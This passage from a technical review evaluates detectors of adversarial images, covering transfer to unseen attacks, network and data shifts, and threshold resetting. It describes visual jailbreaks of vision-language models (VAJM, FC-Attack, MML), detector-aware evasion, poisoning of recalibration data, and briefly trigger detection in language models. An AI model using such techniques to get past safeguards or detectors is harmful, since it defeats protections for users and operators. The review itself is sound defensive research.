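A builder who has examples of only one attack can't pick a better mix of training attacks, but can still choose which features the detector measures. Of two 2025 detectors that take this approach, one uses the features of a large pretrained model and the other uses 51 simple image statistics. Both are usually over 90% accurate on attacks left out of training, although many of those attacks are closely related to the training attack.

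### A small detector on top of CLIP

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* starts from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and sentences into vectors, so that a picture's vector is close to its caption's. Both encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only two small additions.

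The first is an adapter, a two-layer network A that modifies the image vector f:

f* = α·A(f) + (1 − α)·f

where α sets how much of the original vector to replace. The second is a learned prompt, a string of 4 to 24 vectors placed in front of the word "Clean" or "Adversarial" before the text encoder reads it. The detector classifies an image by whether its vector is closer to the "clean" text or the "adversarial" one.

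The parts added to CLIP have about 590,000 trained parameters, compared with 11.18 million in a ResNet-18 trained for the same task. With all eight attacks in the training set, the CLIP detector was 99.87% accurate on FGSM and the ResNet-18 97.92%. The learned prompt alone, with about 12,000 trained parameters, reached 99.49%, so CLIP's features must already separate attacked faces from clean ones quite well. Similarly, the earlier paper *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* put a linear classifier on a different pretrained encoder, and that detector was over 85% accurate on SVHN after training on only five pairs of clean and PGD images.

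The 2025 paper's method is a discriminator, because it trains on both clean and attacked images with the usual cross-entropy loss, though the paper presents it as learning what natural images look like, which would make it a detector trained only on clean images.

### Eight attacks on faces

For the cross-attack test, the researchers trained eight versions of the detector, each on a different attack, and tested every version on all eight attacks. The images showed faces, and the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 5 brightness levels.

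The paper reports accuracy and macro-F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the clean and attacked classes, however many images each contains. With two classes, every mistake counts against both, so the F1 score for a class is

F1 = 2C / (2C + E)

where C is the number of images in that class labelled correctly and E is the total number of mistakes. The table gives macro-F1, with scores on the training attack in italics. The second column gives the lowest score among six closely related attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, R-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM.

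| Trained on | Lowest of the six | TI-FGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.28% | 94.44% | 84.39% |
| BIM | 98.53% | 96.99% | 89.02% |
| PGD | 98.86% | 97.20% | 89.12% |
| R-FGSM | 98.58% | 96.72% | 88.26% |
| MI-FGSM | 98.25% | 95.48% | 85.96% |
| DI-FGSM | *98.94%* | 98.45% | 94.11% |
| TI-FGSM | 94.06% | *99.17%* | 96.69% |
| TIPIM | 91.89% | 97.53% | *98.12%* |

The paper reports that the detector trained on FGSM averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. This is close to the 99.79% average for the five attacks most closely related to FGSM. Across all seven unseen attacks in the paper's table, average accuracy is 98.83% and average macro-F1 is 96.40%.

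The drop to a macro-F1 of 84.39% on TIPIM exaggerates the detector's decline. Accuracy was 94.47%, which is compatible with that macro-F1 only if about 7% of the test images were clean. Out of every 1,000 images, the detector correctly passed about 71 clean ones, caught about 874 attacked ones and made 55 mistakes, giving F1 scores of 0.72 for clean images and 0.97 for attacked ones. Almost all the mistakes must have been missed attacks, because the same detector made only about one mistake per 2,000 images when tested on FGSM. If the clean images and threshold were the same in both tests, it caught about 94% of TIPIM images with a false positive rate below 1%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its macro-F1 would have been about 97%.

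Accuracy is misleading here too, in the other direction. A detector that flagged every image would be 93% accurate on this test set but have a macro-F1 of only 48%.

The paper lists CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, as the source of the clean images, and CelebA-HQ, a reprocessed high-quality version, as the source of the attacked ones. If that is accurate, the task could have been easier, because the detector could have learned to recognise the reprocessing. It can't have relied on that alone, or it would have caught TIPIM images as easily as the other attacked images.

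### Close variants are weak tests

Most of these eight attacks are versions of the same algorithm, so the seven unseen ones are not seven separate tests. BIM and PGD repeat the FGSM step, and R-FGSM takes a random step before it. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so that each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. DI-FGSM, another name for DIM, uses random transformations, and TI-FGSM averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) treats the last three changes as add-ons that can be combined with other gradient attacks.

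*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns against this kind of duplication. It describes BIM and PGD as nearly identical apart from the random start, and says that using both is less informative than using one of them and a different kind of attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists the same problem among the flaws in the evaluation of Sabre, a published defence. In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, two attacks of similar design activated almost exactly the same detector features in an early layer, so learning to detect one in effect meant learning to detect both.

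Close variants still leave different traces. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), a trained network correctly identified 95% to 99.9% of images from each of four PGD settings that differed only in the number and size of the steps. But a detector needs only something that these settings share and clean images lack, and attacks built around the same step are likely to share a lot.

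Duplicates also inflate averages. Adding five more variants on which the FGSM-trained detector scored 99.8% would raise its average accuracy from 98.8% to 99.2%, but we would learn nothing new about the detector. Averaging within each group of related attacks first would prevent this. If the five closest relatives count as one result, TI-FGSM as another and TIPIM as a third, the average accuracy is 97.5% and the average macro-F1 is 92.7%.

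TIPIM is the most distinctive of the eight because of its goal. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, designed TIPIM (which they write TIP-IM) to stop face recognition systems from identifying people in photos shared online. Like MI-FGSM, it takes repeated gradient steps with momentum and stays within a pixel limit. It moves the features of a face away from the real person and towards one of several other people, while an extra loss term keeps the result looking natural. TIPIM is a digital attack that changes the image file, and nobody has to print or wear anything. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about physical attacks, although the detector's paper attributes the low scores to the difference between physical and digital attacks.

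TIPIM is hard to detect mostly because its changes to the image are small. When the limit on those changes rose from 5 to 10 levels, the FGSM-trained detector's macro-F1 on TIPIM rose from 84.39% to 98.76%. On TI-FGSM it fell from 94.44% to 93.87%, so the kind of noise seems to matter more than its strength for that attack. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient by averaging over shifted copies of the image, and a detector trained on grainy FGSM noise may respond less to smooth noise.

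### How much CLIP detects without attack training

A CLIP detector can do well on attacks of this family even if its weights were never trained on an attack. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares each image with ten fixed phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It measures the ten similarities on 200 clean images and finds the direction in which the similarities vary most. A new image's score is how far its similarities lie along that direction.

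Across four protected classifiers, with a limit of 8 levels, AUC was between 0.83 and 0.998 on FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack, and between 0.63 and 0.86 on Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes made by the last two attacks tend to follow the edges of objects, while the other attacks' changes look more like random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. Known attacks played some part in the design, because the researchers chose the phrases by how well they worked on validation images and found some, such as "a noisy image", useless.

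These results suggest that much of the transfer in the eight-attack table comes from CLIP's sensitivity to noise and would have appeared whichever related attack the builder trained on. The table omits Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, the attacks most likely to expose a weakness.

### FeatureLens and its 51 statistics

FeatureLens uses no pretrained network and doesn't need access to the protected model. It reduces each image to 51 numbers:

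- nine describe how the image's energy is divided between coarse and fine detail;
- 39 describe changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, including a 36-part histogram of their directions;
- two measure the density of edges and the strength of texture;
- one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images, using the MMD.

A small classifier then labels the image as clean or attacked. The researchers tried three: a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a curved boundary between the two groups; a network with two hidden layers; and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees. The frequency statistics and the directions of brightness changes mattered most. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) had already found that attacks leave systematic traces in an image's frequencies even when the pixels show nothing obvious.

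The FeatureLens paper also offers a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable, but the proof only constructs a boundary between one clean image and its own attacked copy, which is possible for any two different points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and whether one exists has to be tested by experiment.

The experiments used FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DAmageNet, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. When the training and test attacks matched, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%. The next table gives accuracy, then AUC, for some of the tests on unseen attacks.

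| Trained on | Tested on | SVM | Small network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Carlini–Wagner | 98.0%, 0.987 | 95.8%, 0.994 | 91.6%, 0.998 |
| PGD | DAmageNet | 97.0%, 0.984 | 90.4%, 0.996 | 91.9%, 0.997 |
| Carlini–Wagner | PGD | 98.4%, 0.987 | 99.3%, 0.999 | 99.4%, 0.999 |
| Carlini–Wagner | DAmageNet | 88.8%, 0.980 | 86.2%, 0.992 | 89.8%, 0.993 |

The lowest accuracy in any transfer test was 86.2%, in the bottom row. The paper ranks XGBoost first, with an average accuracy of about 95%, but the SVM's results average 97%. Two older detectors that depend on the protected model averaged between 83% and 86%. All these averages are slightly inflated because a quarter of the tests used a mixture of all four attacks, including the one used in training.

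Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from the threshold. In the weakest test, the small network had an AUC of 0.992. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold set to flag 5% of clean images would catch about 96% of the DAmageNet images. XGBoost ranked images best overall, but its threshold transferred worse than the SVM's.

### How different the four attacks are

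FeatureLens was tested on a wider range of attacks than the CLIP detector, but not as wide a range as its paper suggests. Chen and colleagues made DAmageNet by altering 50,000 ImageNet pictures with a repeated gradient attack on one classifier, VGG19. The FeatureLens paper calls the set "naturally adversarial examples", but that term refers to unaltered photographs that happen to fool classifiers. The attack reduces the importance of the parts of the picture that VGG19 relies on for the right answer, and the altered pictures also fool many other classifiers. Like PGD, it adds noise by following a gradient, though its goal is different.

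The noise in DAmageNet has a root-mean-square size of 7.23 brightness levels, about the same as FGSM with a limit of 7, so it is not especially faint. Statistics of fine detail would probably reveal little about a photograph that fools a classifier without any added noise.

Carlini–Wagner is the most informative test because it searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The SVM trained on PGD reached 98.0% accuracy on it, which is the most impressive result in the table but is hard to reconcile with other work. Krakover and colleagues tested two simple estimates of image noise, and both were at chance on Carlini–Wagner (AUC 0.50 to 0.51), although one scored at least 0.94 on FGSM. The scene-statistics detector that Karkar and colleagues trained on FGSM was also at chance on Carlini–Wagner.

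Using 51 statistics instead of one may explain part of the gap, because the detector can combine several weak signs. The size of the changes to the image may also matter, since some Carlini–Wagner settings make larger changes to get a more confident wrong answer. Reporting the size of the changes alongside accuracy would help to settle this.

### Images made to jailbreak a model

FeatureLens also tests visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a vision-language model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Such a model takes in both images and text. For each size of change, the test used 500 clean ImageNet images and 500 altered ones.

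| Largest change allowed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 86.82% | 0.930 |
| 32 levels | 92.41% | 0.958 |
| 64 levels | 94.83% | 0.970 |
| No limit | 98.20% | 0.987 |

It is unclear whether this counts as an unseen attack. The paper describes splitting the images into 80% for training and 20% for testing, but also says that an already trained detector did the scoring. If the detector was trained on the 80%, the attack was seen; otherwise, the results show transfer from an earlier training set, which the paper doesn't identify.

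Even the smallest limit here is more than three times the 5 levels used in the main CLIP tests. A detector with an AUC of 0.930 would also miss many altered images when screening a stream. If its scores for clean and altered images are normally distributed with equal spread, it would catch about 67% of the altered images at a false positive rate of 5%, and about 41% at 1%.

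## When the protected model or the clean images change

Cross-attack tests usually change only the attack. In practice, the operator may also replace the protected model, attackers may have less access to it than the training attacks required, and the clean images may come from a new camera or be more heavily compressed. Several studies from 2026 tested such changes and found that some of the changes hurt detection more than an unseen attack did.

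### A new attack and a new network

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested the same detectors under both kinds of change. Their own detector compares the features that the classifier computes for an image with the image after "prime quantization", which rounds each pixel value to a neighbouring prime number. On a scale of 0 to 100, for example, 38 becomes 37 or 41, and a secret bit for each pixel decides which. An attack should move the image towards a wrong class in the classifier's features but leave it close to the original in the quantized version. The detector compares the image's neighbours in both, summarizes the mismatch in six numbers, and passes them to an SVM trained on clean and attacked images.

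In these tests, the attacks used for training were FGSM and PGD, both run against ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy on four unseen attacks, first for images made against ResNet-18 and then for those made against another network, FourierNet. The Square attack recolours square regions using only the classifier's outputs, and the spatial attack shifts and rotates the picture.

| Unseen attack | Prime quantization | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing |
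|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.5% → 95% | 71% → 54% | 90% → 73.5% |
| Square | 93.5% → 87% | 88% → 51% | 94.5% → 77% |
| Spatial | 95.5% → 94% | 86% → 64% | 92.5% → 74% |
| Patch | 95% → 96% | 91% → 57% | 89.5% → 72.5% |

The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that each test used about 200 images. With that few images, the prime detector's drop from 97.5% to 95% could be chance, but the Mahalanobis detector's drop from 71% to 54% is too large to be chance.

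The Mahalanobis detector failed on images made against the new network, FourierNet, even when they came from attacks it had trained on. Its accuracy was only 55% on FGSM images and 56% on PGD images.

The two older detectors failed in different ways. The rates here assume that each test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, which fits the reported precision. The Mahalanobis detector's detection rate on Carlini–Wagner fell from 51% to 17%, while its false positive rate stayed at 8% to 9%. Feature squeezing still caught about 90% of Carlini–Wagner images, but its false positive rate rose from 10% to 44%. Attacked images can't affect how a detector scores clean ones, so something else must have changed, most likely the network whose outputs feature squeezing compares.

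It is unclear how much the prime numbers contribute. The prime detector's accuracy stayed between 95% and 96% on every scale Kaul and colleagues tried, up to 100 million steps. With 100 million steps, rounding to a prime moves a pixel by less than a thousandth of a brightness level, which barely changes the image. Yet replacing the primes with evenly spaced values cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, which is hard to explain if rounding has so small an effect.

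### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that takes its inputs from a classifier's inner layers needs new inputs when the classifier is replaced. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps most of the old detector and retrains only the part that connects it to the classifier.

The original detector takes features from four stages of the classifier and turns each into a vector of 128 numbers. It treats the four vectors as the nodes of a graph, with stronger links between more similar ones, and learns to tell clean images from PGD images by the nodes and their links. When the classifier changes, this graph part stays frozen. The new network gets its own layers for producing the four vectors, and a small network R corrects each vector:

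corrected vector = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u))

Here v comes from the new network, and u comes from the old network at the same stage for the same image. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so the correction can move each number by at most 0.1. Training adjusts R and the new layers, using clean and attacked images for the new network. The old network has to keep running after the change, which adds computation to every check.

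The tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of small photographs. All the attacks were detector-aware. Attacks of this kind also cut the prime detector's accuracy to between 84% and 90%. The table shows AUC averaged over datasets, attacks and amounts of training data.

| Change of network | Old detector, unchanged | New detector from scratch | Old detector, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
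| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The first column exaggerates the damage. The attacks lower the detector's score, so an AUC below 0.5 is unsurprising for a detector that no longer works. MobileNetV2's layers also differ in size from the original network's, so the "unchanged" detector received MobileNetV2's features through random, untrained connections. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no score for the old detector on its original network, so the loss caused by changing the network is unknown.

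A new detector trained from scratch is the fairer baseline for the adapted one. With 1% of the training data, the new detector did better, with an AUC of 0.789 against 0.764. From 5% upwards, the adapted detector did better, reaching 0.918 with a quarter of the data, while the new detector stayed at about 0.85.

That plateau may come partly from short training. On CIFAR-10, both methods made five passes of at most 2,560 images each, so neither could use more than 12,800 of the 42,000 training images. The old detector had already trained for ten passes on its original network. On SVHN, however, the new detector got 30 passes, as many as the old one had, yet the adapted detector's lead was largest there, at 0.938 to 0.819. Reusing the old detector therefore seems to improve detection as well as save time.

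An AUC of 0.877 is still modest. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread, the detector would catch about half of attacked images at a false positive rate of 5%. Under the same assumption, the best possible accuracy is about 79%, but the adapted detector reached 71% with the threshold fixed at 0.5, so the threshold also needed adjusting for the new network.

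### Attackers with less access

NeuroTrace transferred well between white-box attacks and black-box ones, which need less access to the classifier. The last column of the table gives the transfer results for each attack. In two other tests, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, using 800 clean and 800 attacked CIFAR-10 images, and then a single detector on all six attacks together.

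| Tested on | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all six | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (white-box) | 96.75% | 99.75% | 100% |
| PGD (white-box) | 97.75% | 99.75% | 96.67% |
| AutoPGD (white-box) | 97.50% | 99.75% | 100% |
| Square (black-box) | 98.00% | 99.75% | 98.33% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 98.50% | 100% | 98.33% |
| SIA (black-box) | 99.00% | 100% | 98.33% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues decline to call the detector from mixed training "attack-agnostic", because it had seen examples of every attack in its test. Its results show that one network can learn to detect six attacks at once, but not how well it would detect a seventh. Only the last column tests unseen attacks.

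In that column, some unseen attacks appear easier to detect than seen ones. One reason may be that those detectors trained on three attacks instead of one. Chance may also play a part, because the test has only 60 images, and a detector with a true accuracy of 96.75% would classify all of them correctly about one time in seven.

The detector trained on black-box attacks raised no false alarms but missed two of 30 PGD images. The one trained on white-box attacks caught every black-box image but flagged one of 30 clean images.

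Reducing the attacker's access to the classifier is a milder change than replacing the network, because it doesn't necessarily produce very different images. SPSA, for example, estimates the classifier's gradient from its outputs, so it changes the image in roughly the same direction as a white-box attack. All six attacks also targeted the same ResNet-20, and all the clean images came from the same dataset.

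### Clean images from a new source

If the clean images change, the discriminator can raise false alarms, because the new images may look more like the attacked training images than the clean ones.

JPEG compression had this effect in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026). The attacked images were artificial faces, altered so that deepfake detection models would accept them as real. The attack detector cropped each image in three ways, recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake detection models changed, and passed the 24 numbers to a random forest. In a pilot test, it had an AUC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of unaltered artificial faces. Kim and colleagues then ran it on a much larger and more varied set, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table gives the false positive rate on real images by estimated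 JPEG quality, where lower quality means heavier compression.

| JPEG quality | Images | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |

Over all 6,002 images, the rate was about 27%, more than fifty times the pilot figure. In a controlled test on 20 real images, re-saving them as JPEGs changed the 24 numbers almost the same way an attack did. Blur, rotation and random noise resembled an attack less.

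The choice of training attacks can cause similar false alarms. Kaul and colleagues count Gaussian blur and an 8-degree rotation as attacks, and their prime detector flagged 73% of the blurred images and 95% of the rotated ones. A camera that is slightly out of focus or mounted at an angle would produce pictures like these.

Changing the data source doesn't always raise the false positive rate. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, trained detectors on simulated particle collisions, some of them altered to fool a classifier. They then ran the detectors on real collisions recorded in 2012 by CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. On average, the detectors flagged hardly more of the real events than of the clean simulated ones. At a strict setting, they passed about 80% of both.

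The results on real events varied more between training runs, so a single deployed detector could do noticeably worse than the average. Two, three or four of ten separately trained detectors flagged the same clean simulated events more often than independent mistakes would explain, so retraining is unlikely to remove these false alarms.

The rates don't apply to photographs, because each event is a list of 87 measurements and physicists check their simulations closely against real data, which nobody does for an unexpected change of camera. But the result does show that a neural network can respond differently to two sets of inputs that pass the usual statistical comparisons. The attack barely altered the distribution of each measurement or the correlations between pairs, yet it changed the classifier's answer on about two-thirds of events. The detector may therefore score new photographs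 differently from the old ones even if their brightness and contrast match, so the builder has to run the detector on them to find out.

The images a robot sees change constantly as the light and surroundings vary. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, present a detector for scene segmentation, in which a model labels each pixel as road, person or another category. FGSM changes of 0.02 cut the average overlap between the model's labels and its original labelling from 1.00 to 0.48. The detector is a pretrained ResNet with only its last layer retrained.

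Sharawy and colleagues give little evidence that their method works. Validation accuracy jumps between about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, as it would with only three test images. They report no false positive rate and no test in new surroundings. They suggest that ResNet-50 may need a stricter threshold than ResNet-18.

### Resetting the threshold

A threshold gives the intended false positive rate only on images like those used to set it. In the 100-dimensional example, the known attack adds 4 to the measurement used as the score. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of clean inputs and 99% of attacked ones. The table shows how these rates change when the scores shift, and what a new threshold can recover.

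| Change in the scores | False positives, old threshold | Detection after resetting to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 1 | 26% | 99% |
| Only clean scores rise by 1 | 26% | 91% |
| Both spreads double | 21% | 64% |

Nearly all incoming images are clean, so a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to 26% adds about 210,000 false alarms per million images. Resetting the threshold on current clean images removes these extra alarms in all three cases, but detection fully recovers only if the scores of clean and attacked images have shifted by the same amount.

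Detectors for text show the same pattern. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers in language models, found that new kinds of prompt shifted the scores of clean prompts but left them distinguishable from those of triggered ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a monitor that detects changes in prompts raised more false alarms when harmless traffic was more varied, with the rate rising from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting its thresholds on representative data lowered the rate to 2.6%.

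A new threshold can't repair a detector that no longer ranks images correctly. Kim and colleagues also tried a Mahalanobis detector, which almost always scored compressed real images higher than attacked ones (AUC 0.022 at JPEG quality 60). Any threshold that caught the attacks would have flagged nearly all the compressed images. A version using five layers had a perfect AUC in the pilot, but it caught none of their 1,002 attacked images after they refitted it to the larger collection. Typical distances had grown nearly sevenfold, and five attempted repairs, including new thresholds, recovered at most 4.4%.

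Resetting the threshold also takes enough clean images. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) points out that 150 aren't enough to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores, there is a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) that the true rate is above 1%. Getting that chance below 5% takes at least 299 images. The images also have to be independent, so 299 frames from one video wouldn't be enough.

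The new images used to reset the threshold must be clean. Suppose the operator aims for a 1% false positive rate, but 2% of these images are attacked and score higher than all the clean ones. The new threshold then falls in the middle of the attacked images' scores, and the detector misses half of such images from then on. An attacker who knows when the operator resets the threshold could cause this, so it is safer to collect the images under supervision than to take them from the incoming stream.

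## Adversarial images aimed at vision-language models

An attacker may want a vision-language model to describe an image incorrectly, or may want to jailbreak it into complying with a harmful request.

The harmful signal can also lie in different places. VAJM alters pixel values, and a single altered image can make a model answer many harmful requests. A detector of pixel noise may catch many such images, as *FeatureLens* did using simple image statistics. FC-Attack draws the harmful request as a flowchart, so the harm is in what the picture shows, with no noise added to the pixels. MML puts mirrored text in the image and a scrambled list of the same words in the prompt. The model has to combine the two to recover the request, so a detector that checks only the image misses the part of the attack in the prompt.

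### Responses to 70 general prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, study attacks that cause a wrong label, the simplest form of wrong description. They protect CLIP-type models, which label an image by finding the sentence, such as "a photo of a ship", whose vector is closest to the image's. The attacker changes the image until a wrong sentence is closest. This change should also disturb the image's similarity to other sentences, which the attacker was not trying to control.

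The detector works as follows:

1. It compares the image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. This gives 70 similarities, s₁ to s₇₀.
2. For each category, it records the total of the positive similarities, the average, the spread and the maximum. Two more numbers describe how evenly the categories share the total and how far the strongest one leads.
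3. It links each prompt to the prompts closest in meaning and adds up wᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)² over the linked pairs, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. The sum is small when related prompts get similar responses. Seven further numbers describe where related prompts disagree and what happens when the responses are smoothed across the links.
4. It measures how far the responses in the two strongest categories are from those of clean training images.
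5. It makes three slightly altered copies of the image, using changes such as a small shift, mild blur or different contrast, and records how much the image's vector and its similarities move.

The length of the image's vector brings the total to 43 numbers, an unusual set of features for an otherwise ordinary discriminator. The discriminator is a small network with three hidden layers that learns to tell clean images from attacked ones, while the CLIP model stays fixed.

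The next table gives AUC for three image encoders (two ViTs and the convolutional ConvNeXt). The first number in each cell is for a detector trained on the attack in that row, and the second is for a detector trained only on PGD. The Flow attack warps the image.

| Images, attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.996 → 0.904 | 0.977 → 0.924 | 0.9995 → 0.969 |
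| CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM | 0.986 → 0.951 | 0.979 → 0.950 | 0.985 → 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 0.999 → 0.966 | 0.998 → 0.948 | 0.999 → 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.990 → 0.978 | 0.986 → 0.962 | 0.989 → 0.978 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| STL-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.982 → 0.934 | 0.975 → 0.921 | 0.997 → 0.971 |
| STL-10, MI-FGSM | 0.970 → 0.941 | 0.954 → 0.934 | 0.984 → 0.941 |
| STL-10, Flow | 0.995 → 0.923 | 0.992 → 0.917 | 0.998 → 0.901 |
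| STL-10, AutoAttack | 0.994 → 0.985 | 0.993 → 0.930 | 0.995 → 0.983 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 → 0.987 | 0.917 → 0.915 | 0.994 → 0.977 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MI-FGSM | 0.998 → 0.995 | 0.947 → 0.928 | 0.9995 → 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Flow | 0.997 → 0.966 | 0.992 → 0.913 | 0.994 → 0.901 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.910 → 0.922 | 0.998 → 0.976 |

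Averaged over the four attacks other than PGD, the detector's AUC is 0.985 when it is trained on the attack being tested and 0.948 when it is trained on PGD. Flow and Carlini–Wagner are better tests of transfer than MI-FGSM and AutoAttack, which closely resemble PGD, especially on Tiny-ImageNet, where a plain iterative attack replaced the standard AutoAttack.

Flow was the easiest attack to detect when the detector was trained on it, with an average AUC of 0.996, and the hardest when the detector was trained on PGD, with an average of 0.928. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread, these AUCs correspond to detection rates of about 98% and about 66% at a false positive rate of 5%. That assumption fits this detector well. In a separate test on PGD, the detector had an AUC of 0.987 and caught 92.85% of attacked images at the same false positive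 rate, close to the 93% predicted under the assumption.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a much simpler score, the model's confidence in its own label, which takes no training on attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, confidence had a higher AUC than the PGD-trained detector in eight of the 12 tests on unseen attacks. Confidence was far less reliable elsewhere, with an AUC as low as 0.58 on STL-10, so the main advantage of the 43 numbers is that they are more consistent.

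The slightly altered copies are the most useful addition to the category statistics, but they also take the most time to process. A full check takes 29 to 30 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A100 processor because the encoder has to run four times, compared with 6 milliseconds for the confidence score. Without the copies, a check takes about 13 milliseconds, but the detection rate on PGD falls from 93% to about 87% at a false positive rate of 5%.

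Detector-aware attacks reduced detection much more than unseen attacks did. AUC fell to between 0.769 and 0.824 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.814 and 0.860 on STL-10. Under the same assumption about scores, the averages imply detection rates of only about 31% and 40% at a false positive rate of 5%. Four detectors that measure where an image's vector lies relative to those of clean images performed even worse, with AUCs of 0.617 to 0.784. *GeoDetect* (2026), which uses measures of this kind, reports that they remain effective against attackers who know about them, but it tested different models and attacks.

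None of these experiments involved a model that answers questions. The prompts are about what kind of thing is in the picture, and a jailbreak may not change that.

### Drawing the caption and comparing the pictures

An earlier method, *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024), has the protected model describe the image, gives the description to an image generator (Stable Diffusion), and compares the generated picture with the original. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a bowl of fruit, the generated picture will show fruit. A separate image encoder turns both pictures into vectors, and the system flags the input if the vectors' similarity is too low.

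No part of MirrorCheck is trained on attacks, but Fares and colleagues used attacked images to set its threshold, choosing the value that maximized the gap between detection rate and false positive rate. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels and aimed to produce a particular false caption. With five encoders averaged together and 1,000 images per test, MirrorCheck caught 87% to 91% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 9% to 14% of clean ones when protecting three captioning models. For Img2Prompt, a question-answering model, it caught 78% to 83% and wrongly flagged 17% to 22%. It may have done worse there partly because an answer to a question often describes less of the picture than a caption does.

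The comparison fails if the attacker used the same encoder to make the adversarial image. In one such case, MirrorCheck flagged 37% of attacked images and 64% of clean ones. Averaging several encoders helps, but accuracy was 55% to 75% when the attacker knew all of them and 80% to 90% when the attacker didn't know two of them. These accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the tests used very few images.

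MirrorCheck can detect a false description, but a jailbroken model may describe the picture correctly and still answer the harmful question. In later tests by other researchers on three question-answering models, its average AUC across six jailbreak attacks was between 0.50 and 0.60. Generating a picture also made it slow, at 2 to 3 seconds per input.

### Detecting jailbreaks without examples of them

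In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector without any attack examples. They used harmless requests and plainly harmful, undisguised ones, each paired with a matching artificial image.

The first stage trains a linear classifier on each layer of the protected model to estimate the probability that a request is harmful, using 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. It discards layers whose classifier is less than 90% accurate on validation data. The probabilities from the remaining layers form a list S for each request. The second stage trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses S and then reconstructs it as Ŝ, on 320 harmless requests. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖Ŝ − S‖², which should be large for a list unlike those of harmless requests.

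This works because a jailbreak is designed to change the model's final answer and leaves traces in earlier layers. On average, the layer classifiers rated disguised requests as less harmful than plain harmful ones, but still clearly more harmful than harmless ones.

Liang and colleagues tested the detector on five attacks. Three manipulate the prompt or image, and two use gradients to alter the image. The table gives the lowest and average AUC over the five attacks, with harmless inputs from two question sets.

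| Protected model | SEED-Bench, lowest | SEED-Bench, average | MM-Vet2, lowest | MM-Vet2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
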